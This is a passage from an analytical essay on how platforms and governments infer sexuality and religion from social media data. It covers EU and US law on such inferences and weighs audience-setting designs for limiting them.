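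Mainz's principle implies that a man who publicly likes enough television series and singers has waived his privacy over his sexuality. Mainz notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share. But a man can know this without knowing which likes matter, and the Twitter users whom Waniek and colleagues tested often failed to recognise such clues. If he didn't know that his likes revealed his sexuality, it is hard to see how he could have agreed to reveal it.

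The objection that Rumbold and Wilson demand too much is also weaker when a program makes the prediction. A friend may be unable to avoid noticing that a man is gay, and Rumbold and Wilson accept that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference they can't help making. But using a program to score 10,000 men is deliberate, so that exception doesn't apply.

The evidence on sexuality supports Barocas and Nissenbaum's point that data from a few people who disclose a trait can be enough to infer it in others. Gaydar trained its model on 33 openly gay men, and the 2023 re-analysis of likes trained its model on about 1,050, less than half a percent of its volunteers. These men are probably not representative of all gay men, but an observer can still apply the models to everyone else.

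"Tyranny" is an unfair word for what those men did, though. The 2023 model also needed data from more than 21,000 straight men who had stated their interest in women. In the invented example about religion, the silent Muslims were easier to identify because the Christian majority was open about its faith.

In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz argue that people who share facts about themselves do not generally violate the privacy of others who resemble them, though they leave room for exceptions such as identical twins who share a genetic disease. One of their premises is that people can have a duty only if they can find out the facts it depends on. An openly gay man who fills in his profile can't know which of his likes will later help a model reveal a stranger's sexuality. Whoever trains the model or runs it on that stranger is in a much better position to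 know.

Both sides mostly discuss correct predictions. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their privacy, and sets such cases aside. Yet a rule against revealing true secrets would not cover the straight men whom a model wrongly flags as gay, and these men made up most of the list at the looser threshold in the earlier calculation.

Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest judging what people do with the data, as well as whether someone consented to its collection. They compare this with medicine, where a review board must approve a study before researchers may ask patients for consent. Under that approach, the volunteers' agreement to share their own likes would not settle whether anyone may use the resulting model to search for gay men.

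## Who draws such inferences, and what does the law restrain?

The best evidence that companies act on such inferences comes from advertising, because Facebook used to show users the interests it had assigned to them, which it called ad preferences. Advertisers chose their audiences from the same list, so a company that asked for people interested in watches could reach any user with the preference "Watches". Facebook based the preferences on what people did on its own site and on outside websites and apps where it was present. Users could delete a preference, but very few knew this.

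One of the researchers who first audited these labels saw an ad inviting him to rent places from "the gay community". González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018), in *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe*, report that he then found "Homosexuality" among his preferences. He had not stated his orientation on Facebook or agreed to ads based on it.

The researchers collected 5.5 million preferences from more than 4,500 people who installed their browser extension. Using software and a panel of 12 people, they picked out 2,092 different preferences that seemed to relate to ethnicity, politics, religion, health or sexual orientation. The average participant had 16 of them. According to Facebook's tool for estimating how many people an advertiser can reach, 73% of users in the EU had at least one of the 500 most common of these preferences.

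In *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?*, Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues (2019) extended the count to 197 countries and found that 67% of users had at least one sensitive label. An expert at Spain's data protection agency checked a shorter list of 15 labels, and 33% of users had at least one of these. Even the shorter list includes veganism and alternative medicine, but some of its labels concern sexuality and religion more directly.

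| Label | Africa | America | Asia | Europe | Oceania | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 2.7% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| LGBT community | 3.9% | 13.9% | 5.4% | 11.9% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Bible | 13.3% | 14.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 9.7% |
| Judaism | 11.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Buddhism | 2.9% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

These labels record an interest, which is weaker evidence of a trait than it looks. In Afghanistan, 12.3% of users had the label "Homosexuality", about twice the share in Europe. If 4.3% of Afghan users were gay, the share among men in the 2013 study of likes, and all of them had the label, about two-thirds of those labeled would still be straight. Some may have received the label because they clicked on a news story or commented on a hostile post. In Saudi Arabia, where homosexuality can carry the death penalty,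 Facebook had given the label to 540,000 people. Cuevas and colleagues urged the company to stop using it in countries where homosexuality is illegal.

The labels were in everyday commercial use, and advertisers could see how many people had a label but not their names. The researchers roughly estimated that an attacker could identify these people with a deceptive ad that tricked them into giving their details, at a cost of between €0.015 and €1.50 per person.

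The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of sensitive data, took effect in May 2018 and made almost no difference to these numbers. The share of EU users with a sensitive label had fallen three percentage points by October 2018, but by February 2019 it was only one point below its level before the law. Facebook did withdraw a few labels, including "Islam", "Quran" and "Christianity".

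### After Meta removed the labels

Facebook's parent company, Meta, began a larger removal of targeting options in January 2022. Chen (2021) announced it for the company in *Updating Meta’s Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*. The options to be removed included "LGBT culture", "same-sex marriage", "Catholic Church" and "Jewish holidays".

The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) reports that some of the remaining options reached nearly the same people as those Meta removed. Meta removed "BET", a television network for Black audiences, but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", which had a 99% audience overlap with it. Advertisers who could no longer choose "Gay pride" could reach more than 13 million of the same users through "RuPaul's Drag Race". The article does not give the size of the "Gay pride" audience, so 13 million could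 be most of it or a small part.

Advertisers were using such proxies. Starbucks promoted a pistachio latte to people interested in telenovelas, K-pop and contemporary R&B. Facebook itself advertised its groups to users interested in *Vibe*, a magazine that could stand in for the removed terms about Black audiences.

The most useful evidence about sexuality comes from a medical research group that recruits gay and bisexual men for studies. When the term "LGBT culture" disappeared, its recruiter, Daniel Carr, switched to terms such as "RuPaul's Drag Race", and recruitment stayed steady. Carr said the change had made his work more complicated, but "it's not actually changed anything". This is one recruiter's experience, but he had a practical reason to notice if the proxies stopped working.

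Meta quietly removed several of the proxies after The Markup asked about them, but declined to explain how it decides which options are sensitive. It later announced another round of removals, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Remove More Detailed Targeting Options Deemed 'Sensitive'*. Removing individual options has the same weakness as hiding individual likes, because other proxies for the same trait can remain.

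### What a feed seems to know

In July 2026, news stories suggested that TikTok might know users were queer before they knew it themselves. Out's *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026) describes the study behind this claim, a set of 20 in-depth interviews with LGBTQ+ people aged 18 to 60 in two Australian cities. Several felt the app had recognised their identity before they did. The University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) reports that the researchers coined the term "algorithmic outing" for this experience.

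Interviews can record what people perceived, but not what TikTok's software inferred. The app recommends videos based partly on which ones a person likes or lingers on, so a woman who lingers on videos by lesbian couples will probably see more of them even if the system never assigns her an orientation. People may also remember a feed that matched their sexuality better than one that didn't. Because every participant was LGBTQ+, the interviews could not show how often straight users get the same videos.

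The participants protected themselves by using privacy settings, keeping multiple accounts and watching without posting. These precautions hide activity from other people, but the app still records what someone watches. A 25-year-old lesbian explored her identity anonymously through a profile without her name, but her recommendations could still have revealed her sexuality to a relative who glanced at her phone.

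### What governments buy and monitor

The Catholic priest in the Mobilewalla complaint is still the clearest case of someone being outed with commercial data. The group that exposed him used records of where his phone had been, so it did not need to predict anything from his likes or friends.

Data brokers also sell to the American government. Investigators generally need a warrant or other legal process to obtain sensitive records from a phone or internet company, but they can buy similar records from a broker without one. Bowman and Dwyer (2026) explain this "data broker loophole" and report that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told lawmakers at a March 2026 hearing that the Justice Department buys commercial data, which law enforcement uses in its operations. The National Security Agency buys records of Americans' internet activity, which can reveal their associations and beliefs, according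 to the Brennan Center (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Thomson Reuters gives Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to databases that include people's ethnicity and social media posts.

The evidence on AI monitoring of social media mostly concerns political views. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) gives examples from both sides of politics. In 2021 a US Postal Service programme used AI tools to track what right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram posted about protests. In 2025 ICE sought contractors who could use AI to sort social media posts by sentiment, and the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine foreign students' accounts. The group wants Congress to ban police forces that receive federal money from using such sentiment analysis on whole populations. The 2025 examples show what the agencies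 planned, but not whether the tools worked.

None of these examples shows an agency predicting who is gay or Muslim, but the agencies have the data to try. Guariglia (2026), testifying to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that AI drastically increases what they can do with that data. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether agencies make such predictions. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) was still calling on Congress that November to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses them.

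Some politicians want to close the loophole. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Calls on Congress to Close Loophole* (2026) describes a letter from 17 attorneys general asking Congress to require warrants for federal access to Americans' digital data. The letter (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026) cites the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 as a possible start. In May 2026 a House committee added limits on such purchases to a funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026), but a committee vote is only an early step towards a law.

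### What European law treats as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. It has ten exceptions. The two that matter most for a social network are explicit consent and data that a person has "manifestly made public".

González Cabañas and colleagues argued that in most cases neither exception covered Facebook's labels. A user who likes a page has not explicitly agreed to a label about their sexuality, and Facebook's terms did not mention sensitive data. Spain's data protection agency had already fined the company €1.2 million in 2017, under an older law, partly for using specially protected data for advertising without consent.

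Article 9 does not mention inference, so it was unclear whether the prohibition covered data that implied a trait without stating it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in case C-184/20 in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses or partners. A man's declaration did not state his sexual orientation, but readers could usually infer it from his partner's name. The court ruled that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, even though it reveals the trait only indirectly.

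Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's practice of linking Facebook accounts to people's activity on other websites and apps, which could include gay dating sites. The court ruled that Article 9 applies if the linked data can reveal a protected trait, even if the conclusion is wrong or the company was not looking for it. The prohibition can therefore protect a straight man whom a company wrongly labels as gay, whereas the philosophers discussed earlier mostly set false predictions aside.

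The same judgment narrowed the exception for public data. A person who clicks "like" on another site makes that data manifestly public only if they have deliberately chosen settings that show it to everyone. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In October 2024, the court ruled in his case, C-446/21, that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised ads.

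The clues in the first two cases were fairly direct. It is less clear how the court would treat a like for *Desperate Housewives*, which reveals little unless combined with other likes. If a company's model labels a man gay from his likes, the label is surely sensitive data. But if every like that could contribute to such a label is also sensitive, Article 9 covers almost everything a social network records.

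A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published in November 2025, but added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite efforts to keep them out. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

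### The European ban on sensitive ad targeting

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses the sensitive categories of data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. The GDPR allows a company to process such data if the person explicitly consents, but consent does not lift the DSA's ban on these ads. The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since 2023.

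The ban had an early effect on LinkedIn, which let advertisers target members of particular groups. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, complained with three partners that this could reveal members' sensitive traits. EDRi's *Privacy win* reports that the European Commission asked LinkedIn for information and the company dropped the option. According to a Commission statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), targeting people by traits "revealed" through group membership could have broken the ban. No one had ruled on that question when LinkedIn dropped the option. Its advertisers can still use other personal data, because the ban covers only the categories in Article 9, as EUbusiness notes.

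X appears to have allowed similar targeting. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) examined ads that a limited number of major advertisers ran between September 2023 and May 2025. Dell Technologies had used keywords about sexual orientation, faith and specific medicines to target people. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had used keywords about sexual orientation, faith and ethnic origin to exclude people from its ads. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, says that advertisers on X could choose to reach only users who had never interacted with "LGBT" posts.

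Nine organisations summarised their July 2025 complaint in CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025). X could reply that its advertisers chose keywords, not traits, and that someone who interacts with LGBT posts may be gay, a supportive friend or a hostile commenter. But if regulators follow the court's reasoning in the Meta case, it should not matter whether the inference about that person is correct.

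The ban would be harder to apply to an ad system that learns by itself who is likely to click. Goethals and colleagues pointed out that such a system can learn to target gay users without anyone naming sexuality as a criterion. A regulator would find no forbidden keyword to object to and would have to examine who received the ads. The ban does not cover an ad that a company places beside a video about Ramadan, because placing it there requires no profile of the viewer.

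### American state laws

In the United States, protection against inferences depends partly on the state. Colorado has a special category for "sensitive data inferences", such as a conclusion about someone's religion based on phone location data that show a visit to a mosque. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies generally have to delete these inferences within hours unless they have consent.

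California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of someone, so people can ask to see them. But the right to deletion covers information the business collected from the consumer, which seems to leave out conclusions the business reached itself. A woman might therefore be able to find out that a company has labeled her Muslim without being able to make it delete the label.

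Speakers at an online panel covered by StateScoop said that many other state laws also leave inferences out of deletion rights or definitions of sensitive data. One of them, Nicholas Stewart of the Justice Education Project, said that privacy law covers what people share and what companies sell but "does not govern what they infer".

Even a law that covers inferences can be hard to apply to people with no account. A company may know of a man only through his friends' contact lists. The IAPP asks how the company could notify him or honour his request if he has never dealt with it, and says that neither the GDPR nor American laws clearly address people discovered through others' data. Colorado's consent rule would be particularly awkward here, since the company would have to contact a stranger for permission to infer his religion.

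### Solove's objection to consent and sensitive categories

Solove argues that inference undermines both main tools of privacy law, one of which is consent. Privacy laws generally require a company to tell people what data it collects and give them a choice. The customers whose pregnancies Target predicted had no real choice, because they did not know that their shopping revealed they were pregnant.

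Solow-Niederman (2022) similarly argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that people cannot anticipate which of their seemingly irrelevant data need protection, and that companies can also draw on data from many other people. Better privacy notices would not have helped the gay men on Friendster who became easier to identify as other users disclosed more.

The other tool is a list of sensitive categories with stronger protection, as in Article 9. A company can avoid a list that doesn't cover inferences by collecting ordinary data and predicting sensitive traits from it. But if the law covers all data that could support a sensitive inference, nearly all data becomes sensitive. Solove concludes that privacy laws are "in a bind" with no easy escape.

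Solove cites the AUC figures discussed earlier, which make inference look more accurate than it is, but his argument does not depend on high accuracy.

The problem may be less severe than Solove suggests, because a law could treat ordinary data as sensitive only when someone uses them to infer a sensitive trait. A California provision works similarly. It lets people limit how businesses use their sensitive information, except when a business handles it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. Under such a test, a like for *Wicked* would be ordinary data if a platform used it to count the musical's fans, but sensitive if the platform used it to find gay men. The test could miss a feed or ad system that infers the trait without anyone intending it to, and the EU's court has ruled that intention does not matter under Article 9.

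### Regulating use or harm instead

Solove would rather regulate data according to harm and risk, as he argues in his 2024 article *Data Is What Data Does*. In a summary on his website, TeachPrivacy, he calls sensitive data "a dead end" and the existing categories arbitrary. Under a law based on harm, the legal treatment of a list of gay men would depend on what someone did with it and what could happen to the people on it, rather than on whether each like on their profiles was sensitive.

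Carr's recruitment ads are a good argument for this approach. Meta's removals made it harder to invite gay men to take part in medical research, but left proxies that advertisers with worse intentions could still use. A rule about harm could allow the invitation and forbid an ad designed to expose the people who click on it. Goethals and colleagues add that some gay users feel safe and would welcome ads for drag shows. A platform that tried to protect everyone by removing data would have to exclude so many harmless pages that these users would lose the choice to see such ads.

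But harmful inference is hard to distinguish from useful inference. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, Ohm (2021) reviewed an earlier version of Solow-Niederman's article and noted its concession that inference can also be science. The 2013 study of likes, for example, warned the public about a danger but also showed others how to build the model.

A legal test based on harm may also protect people too late. Nobody can reverse an outing, and a man who loses a job because of a secret prediction may never learn why. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points to an alternative in cases about biometric data, where courts have recognised that creating a faceprint, a digital record of someone's face, is significant even without further use. A court could treat a new record labelling someone gay the same way, but this would extend existing law, as the article presents the biometric cases as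 limited signals.

Others want to regulate the ability to make inferences. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that rights to see, correct or delete data do little to protect people from what a model can infer. It proposes mandatory impact assessments and rules on models' inferential capabilities. This could work for large language models, which few companies can build, but would be much harder to apply to a method as simple as the 2013 one.

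Deletion rights would be a poor substitute for any of these rules. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a response to an article about data brokers, explains that such rights leave individuals to fight a system that can reconstruct what they delete. A closeted man would have to find every broker, ask each to erase his data, and ask again whenever they collected more.

A rule about how data is used seems to suit statistical inference better than a list of sensitive items, but it can work only if someone can see that use. AI Forensics could examine the ads on X because the company's public archive lists the keywords advertisers chose. Meta's archive contains only basic demographic information about an ad's audience, so the same kind of targeting would be much harder to detect there.

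## What should audience settings do about inference?

An audience setting attaches a list of permitted viewers to an item. When someone opens a profile, the platform checks the list for each item and shows those that include this viewer. If A(i) is the list for item i, a viewer v sees the set

S(v) = {every item i for which v is on the list A(i)}

The user decides what goes into S(v) one item at a time, but a viewer can infer a trait from the whole set. The relevant measure is P(trait | S(v)), the probability of the trait given everything this viewer can see. A user can approve every item for an audience without learning what the items reveal together.

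Facebook also has a "Friends except…" option, which shares posts with all friends apart from those the user names. Privacy International's *Facebook* recommends it as one possible default. Facebook explained in 2013 that a chosen audience stayed in place for later posts until the user changed it (*Teens Now Start With “Friends” Privacy for New Accounts*). Under that rule, someone who made one post public and forgot to switch back would make the next one public too.

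### What "friends only" leaves in view

The table shows what happens when a Facebook user limits all their posts and photos to friends.

| Observer | What "friends only" removes | What the observer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | The user's posts and photos | The user's friend list, unless they hide it separately; friends' public friend lists; public groups; tags and comments on other people's public pages |
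| Friend | Nothing | Everything the user shares with friends, and what mutual friends post about them |
| Connected app | Nothing that the user has let the app collect | Account details, sometimes on a continuing basis |
| Platform | Nothing | Every item, whatever its audience, and much of what the user does on other sites |

The last two rows draw partly on Consumer Reports' *Facebook Privacy Settings You Should Change Right Now*. Millions of other apps and websites send information about their visitors to Facebook's parent company, Meta. A "Clear History" button disconnects this information from the user's account so that Meta can't use it to target ads, but Meta keeps a copy.

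### The defaults in 2026

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Johnson, Egelman and Bellovin (2012), in *Facebook and Privacy*, cite a 2005 count in which only three people, or 0.06% of a university's network, had changed Facebook's default settings.

Facebook (2014) announced that a new user's first post would go to friends by default. For most people, the default had been public. An Australian government guide, eSafety's *Controlling your Facebook privacy settings*, says that new profiles are public by default. Both may be right, since parts of a profile have their own settings. For example, the friend list is public by default, according to HowStuffWorks' *How to Hide Friends on Facebook*. The 2014 change did not affect older posts, and Consumer NZ warns that anything from before that year is probably still public unless the user has limited it.

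Instagram accounts are public by default, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to make your Instagram account private on iPhone or web*. The UK Safer Internet Centre explains that making an account private hides its posts and its lists of followers and followed accounts from people the user has not approved. *Meta rolls out automated safety controls for teen accounts* (Khosa, 2026) reports that Meta automatically moves users aged 13 to 17 to more private settings on Instagram and Facebook.

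Meta's *New Instagram Features to Help You Connect* (2025) announced a tab that shows people which public videos their friends have liked or commented on. By default, the tab shows a user's activity to every follower they follow back (Make Tech Easier's *How to Hide Likes & Comments in Instagram Reels Friends Tab*). The 2013 model needed only likes, and many people probably don't think of a like as something they have told their friends.

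By default, a LinkedIn user's direct connections can browse the user's other connections, according to LinkedIn help pages quoted in Closely's *How to Hide LinkedIn Connections*. A user can turn this off, but the State of Indiana's *What People Can See on Your Profile* says that members can still see any connections they share with the user.

### Strangers and colleagues

Johnson and colleagues found that Facebook's settings worked fairly well against strangers. In early 2011 they surveyed 260 American users through an app that also checked what a stranger could see. It found that 94.6% blocked strangers from their posts or their photos and 84.6% blocked them from both, though some may have kept a default setting.

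Among the participants, 53.8% had a public friend list, but only 14.2% had a public wall, the page where posts appeared. At least 39% had therefore hidden their posts from strangers while leaving their friend list public. They were probably thinking about embarrassing photographs, and a list of names seems harmless by comparison.

The settings worked less well among friends. For each participant, the app picked nine friends and ten posts at random. Participants said how they knew each friend and how they would feel if groups such as coworkers or family saw each post. In 43 cases, or 16.5%, a participant was uncomfortable sharing at least one post with a group that included one of the nine friends.

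The paper's abstract describes this as discomfort about "a specific friend", but the participants answered about groups. The app also couldn't check whether participants had already hidden the post from those people. On the other hand, nine friends were usually less than 3% of a participant's friends, so a survey covering more of them would probably have found more conflicts.

Participants were more often uncomfortable with coworkers seeing the posts than with immediate family seeing them. Of the 117 participants with a coworker among the nine friends, 14 were uncomfortable with coworkers seeing at least one of the ten posts. Of the 37 with an immediate family member among the nine, only one was uncomfortable with family seeing at least one.

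Facebook already had a tool for this problem, the custom friend list, but Johnson and colleagues concluded that it had largely failed. Participants had made 555 lists, but only 100 were for privacy and 14 for coworkers, and they could no longer say why they had made 83 of the lists. Ninety-two participants said they had changed the audience of a single post, but 45 of them turned out to mean their general settings. Lists fail partly because people make them before they know which situations they will need them for.

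A survey of 299 students at Michigan State University had more favourable results. Ellison, Vitak and colleagues report in *Negotiating Privacy Concerns and Social Capital Needs in a Social Media Environment* that 78% said they limited some content to specific friends, though some may have misunderstood the question, as half of those 92 people did. The students who limited content also reported getting more support and useful contacts from their network. This may be because they felt free to share more, or because people with large networks have more need to separate their audiences. The students who limited content had 462 Facebook friends on average, compared with 343 for the others.

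Neither survey asked what a coworker could work out from the posts that people were happy to share.

### A clearer menu

If people choose the wrong audience because the menus are confusing, clearer menus should help. Paul, Puscher and Strufe (2015) tested this in *Private Date Exposure in Facebook* with a browser extension that put a coloured box beside each item. Green meant visible to everyone, yellow to friends, blue to selected friends and red to nobody. Users could change the setting by clicking the box.

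Among 4,182 users whose settings were compared before and after using the extension, 22.3% became more restrictive overall, 19.6% became less restrictive, and 5.4% made changes that cancelled out. Another 52.1% changed nothing, although this group included inactive users and people for whom the extension didn't work. The number who loosened their settings is striking because the users were mostly German and had all chosen to install a privacy tool.

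People given a clearer menu hid their friend lists more often than they opened them, but opened their religious and political views more often than they hid them. They were also more likely to remove a custom audience than to add one. The menu seems to have given them more of what they wanted, which for many included letting others know their religion.

Each coloured box still described only one item. A man could turn his "religious views" box red without seeing any sign that the items in his yellow and green boxes could also indicate his religion. Paul and colleagues did warn that a public friend list makes inference easier, and more than a third of the users left theirs public.

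### Other people's settings

A user's own settings don't cover what friends reveal. *unFriendly* (Thomas, Grier and Nicol, 2010) measured how often this happened in more than 83,000 profiles from two regional Facebook networks. It looked for what it called privacy conflicts, such as a hidden friendship that shows up on the friend's public list. Wall posts can also cause conflicts, because if Alice writes on Bob's wall, Bob's settings determine who can read the post.

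The average private profile had 96 such exposures in one network and 66 in the other, counting both friendships and wall posts. The real numbers were probably higher, because the data included only about a third of the users' friends.

The researchers then tested whether the exposures revealed hidden traits. They took people with open profiles, hid the details in those profiles, and predicted the details from what friends' pages showed. The table gives the results for people with more than 50 exposures, who made up about a quarter of the profiles.

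| Trait | Always give the most common answer | Use exposed friends | Use exposed wall posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 75.5% | 83.5% | 53.8% |
| Political views | 51.5% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Gender | 61.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Predicting religion from exposed friends produced about a third fewer errors than guessing. Friends were much more likely to share a religion than a gender. Predictions from wall posts were worse than guessing, but the program only counted words, and a language model would presumably infer more from the posts.

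Fewer than 15% of the users stated a religion. The 83.5% figure therefore applies only to people who stated one, and those who didn't may have had different kinds of friends.

Thomas and colleagues proposed joint control as a remedy. Everyone who appears in an item sets an audience for it, and the platform shows it only to people on all of the lists:

permitted viewers = A(owner) ∩ A(person 1) ∩ A(person 2) ∩ …

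The symbol ∩ means "in both". The researchers built working versions of a friend list and a wall that followed this rule. If someone had set no audience, the program hid their name or message.

The rule works best for a friendship, which involves only two people, and less well for a group photograph. Suppose four people appear in a photograph, each with 100 friends, but only five people are friends with all four. Only those five and the four themselves can see it. The permitted audience shrinks toward nobody as an item involves more people, a drawback acknowledged in the paper. One cautious guest who appears in a couple's wedding photographs could prevent most of the couple's relatives from seeing them.

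Joint control also requires the platform to identify the people who appear in an item. Tags make this easy, but a sentence such as "my boss is off to Mecca" has no tag. To apply joint control there, software would have to work out who the boss is.

### Hiding friend lists by default

A simpler version of the same idea is to make every friend list private by default. Make Tech Easier's *How to Hide Your Facebook Friends List from Others* points out that hiding a list works fully only if friends hide theirs too. A private default would hide most friendships on both friends' lists.

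Suppose a man with 50 friends hides his friend list, and 53.8% of his friends leave theirs public, as in the 2011 survey. A stranger who checks everyone else's public lists can still find about 27 of his friendships. If a new default cut the public share to 10%, the stranger would find about five.

In the earlier example, three openly gay friends out of 50 gave a man a 45% chance of being gay. With 53.8% of lists public, the chance that a stranger finds none of those three friends is 0.462³, or about 10%. With 10% public, it is 0.9³, or about 73%. (This assumes that the three choose their settings independently.)

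Hiding lists by default also makes a hidden list less revealing, because an observer can infer almost nothing about someone from a setting that nearly everyone has.

Regulators have started to ask platforms to hide friend lists, at least for children. KBY Technologies' *Meta to Hide UK Teens' Friend Lists on Facebook and Instagram* reports that Meta will hide the friend and follower lists of British 13- to 17-year-olds after pressure from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The first changes are due by 18 December 2026. The case for hiding these lists is just as strong for adults who want to keep a sensitive trait private.

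Hiding friend lists by default has a drawback, because the lists are useful. They help people check that an account belongs to the right person, and Ellison and colleagues cite research suggesting that visible connections help strangers find common ground. Users who want those benefits could make their lists visible again. Even with lists hidden, friends can reveal their connection by commenting on each other's public posts, and the platform still has the whole friendship graph. The default would not have reduced the privacy leak factor measured in the Friendster study, because the observer in that study was the network itself.

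### One setting for a whole topic

A user could set a rule such as "nothing about religion to colleagues" instead of choosing an audience for each post. The platform would apply the rule to old and new posts, likes, groups and profile fields. This suits the way people keep secrets, since someone hiding their religion wants to hide the fact itself rather than any particular item.

The best evidence for hiding whole topics is indirect. It comes from the earlier finding that cloaking groups of likes protected people for longer than cloaking single likes. But Facebook's own page categories worked less well than groups drawn from the data, so a topic that sounds right to a user may leave out many of the likes that reveal their traits.

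Meta already offers some settings by topic, but they control what the user sees. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists ways to see less political content and to hide posts containing chosen words. Users can also ask in the ad settings for fewer ads about subjects such as alcohol or parenting, though Consumer Reports notes that Meta doesn't guarantee they will see none. A man who asks for fewer ads about pregnancy after a miscarriage in the family may see fewer, but Meta may still draw the same conclusions about him.

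It is hard to decide which posts a topic rule should cover. A narrow rule about religion would hide a post about prayer but leave one about choir practice visible. A broad rule would also hide the choir, the Christmas market and possibly a holiday in Rome, and could hide so much that the user's colleagues might notice she never seemed to post. Paul and colleagues' results suggest that many people don't enjoy managing separate groups of friends. A topic rule reduces that work, but the user still has to say who counts as a colleague.

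### Warning people before they post

Unlike the other designs, a warning could show users how much a post would reveal about them. Before a woman posts, a tool would estimate how likely a member of the chosen audience is to think she is Muslim, given what they can already see, and how much the new post would add. If the probability based on her visible items is 10% and the post is twice as common among Muslims as among others, the tool would show a rise to 18%.

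Viejo and Sánchez (2016) write in *Enforcing Transparent Access to Private Content in Social Networks* that tools to score a profile and warn when it reveals too much have existed since about 2009. These tools based their scores on profile fields such as address or religious views. Priva-See, the phone app described earlier, did something similar with messier data, and about half of its users said they would change their apps' permissions afterwards.

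A low estimate could falsely reassure people, because it would reflect only one model's prediction on one day. A high estimate for a rare trait, such as being gay, would often be wrong, though it could still be useful to a straight man whose colleagues might make the same mistake. Displaying an estimate could also be dangerous. A closeted teenager would not want "your family may think you are gay" to appear on a phone that a parent sometimes picks up.

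To warn a person that their religion can be inferred, such a tool has to connect that person's items with religion, which is the same calculation an intruder would make. It does not have to keep the answer, though, or run on the platform's computers. Priva-See deleted both the data and the inferences once people had finished with it, which Radway and colleagues describe as a way to study the risk without exploiting anyone. A tool that ran entirely on the phone would not have to send anything.

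For likes, a very simple tool might be enough. The 2013 model reduces to one weight for each of 55,814 pages. A phone could store that table, add up the weights of its owner's likes and show the total. However, anyone could use the same table to score their neighbours. Keeping it on a server would prevent this, but the server's owner would then learn which traits each user was worried about revealing.

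Audience settings can give users some help without inferring anything about them. Paul and colleagues mention a proposal by Lipford and others to show users their profile as a particular audience would see it. A woman could view her page as a colleague would and judge it for herself. She would notice the photograph from the mosque, but the experiments described earlier, in which people recognised at most about half of the clues, suggest she would miss much of the rest.

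General warnings also avoid the problem. When an Android app requests access to someone's contacts or calendar, the system's consent screen names the data but doesn't give the reason for the request. It could add that a calendar may reveal a person's religion or health. Everyone would see the same warning, so the phone wouldn't need any information about its owner. But people would probably soon stop reading it, as they do with most notices of this kind.

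### A different version for each audience

Ordinary settings either show a post or hide it. Viejo and Sánchez designed a system that varies how much detail each reader sees. In their example, a user writes "I have a lung cancer". Close friends read exactly that, other friends read "I have a tumor", and everyone else, including the platform, reads "I have a disease".

The user first answers questions about topics such as health, religion and sexuality, saying how much each group may learn. The software then finds the noun phrases in each new post and calculates how informative each one is:

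IC(t) = −log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of web pages that contain the term t. A term on one page in 1,000 scores about 10, and a term on one page in a million scores about 20. If a term scores above the limit for a group, the software replaces it with a vaguer term that scores below the limit, or removes it if there isn't one.

Only the vaguest version appears as text on the social network. The software encrypts the more detailed terms, hides them inside an ordinary-looking image, and posts the image with the text. Readers who have the software and the right key see the version meant for them. Anyone else sees a picture and a post about a disease.

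Unlike the other designs, this one hides the original words from the platform without needing its cooperation. But both the writer and the readers have to install the software. A friend without it will see "I have a disease" instead of the original words and may be alarmed.

The measure of sensitivity is also doubtful, because it treats rare words as revealing and common words as safe. "Trombone" probably appears on fewer web pages than "church", so the software would treat playing the trombone as more sensitive than going to church. It also judges terms separately, so five phrases that each fall below the limit could together reveal the user's religion, which is the same problem audience settings have.

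A language model could now write the versions more smoothly and take a whole post into account, as the rewriting tools described earlier do. But friends and colleagues talk to each other, so somebody may still discover that there are two versions. A reader who gets the vague version can also still combine it with everything else they know about the writer.

### A switch against inference

All these designs except the hidden images leave the platform free to infer any trait. A more direct remedy would be a setting such as "do not infer my religion". The platform would then have to stop storing a label or score for that trait, and stop using one in its ads and recommendations.

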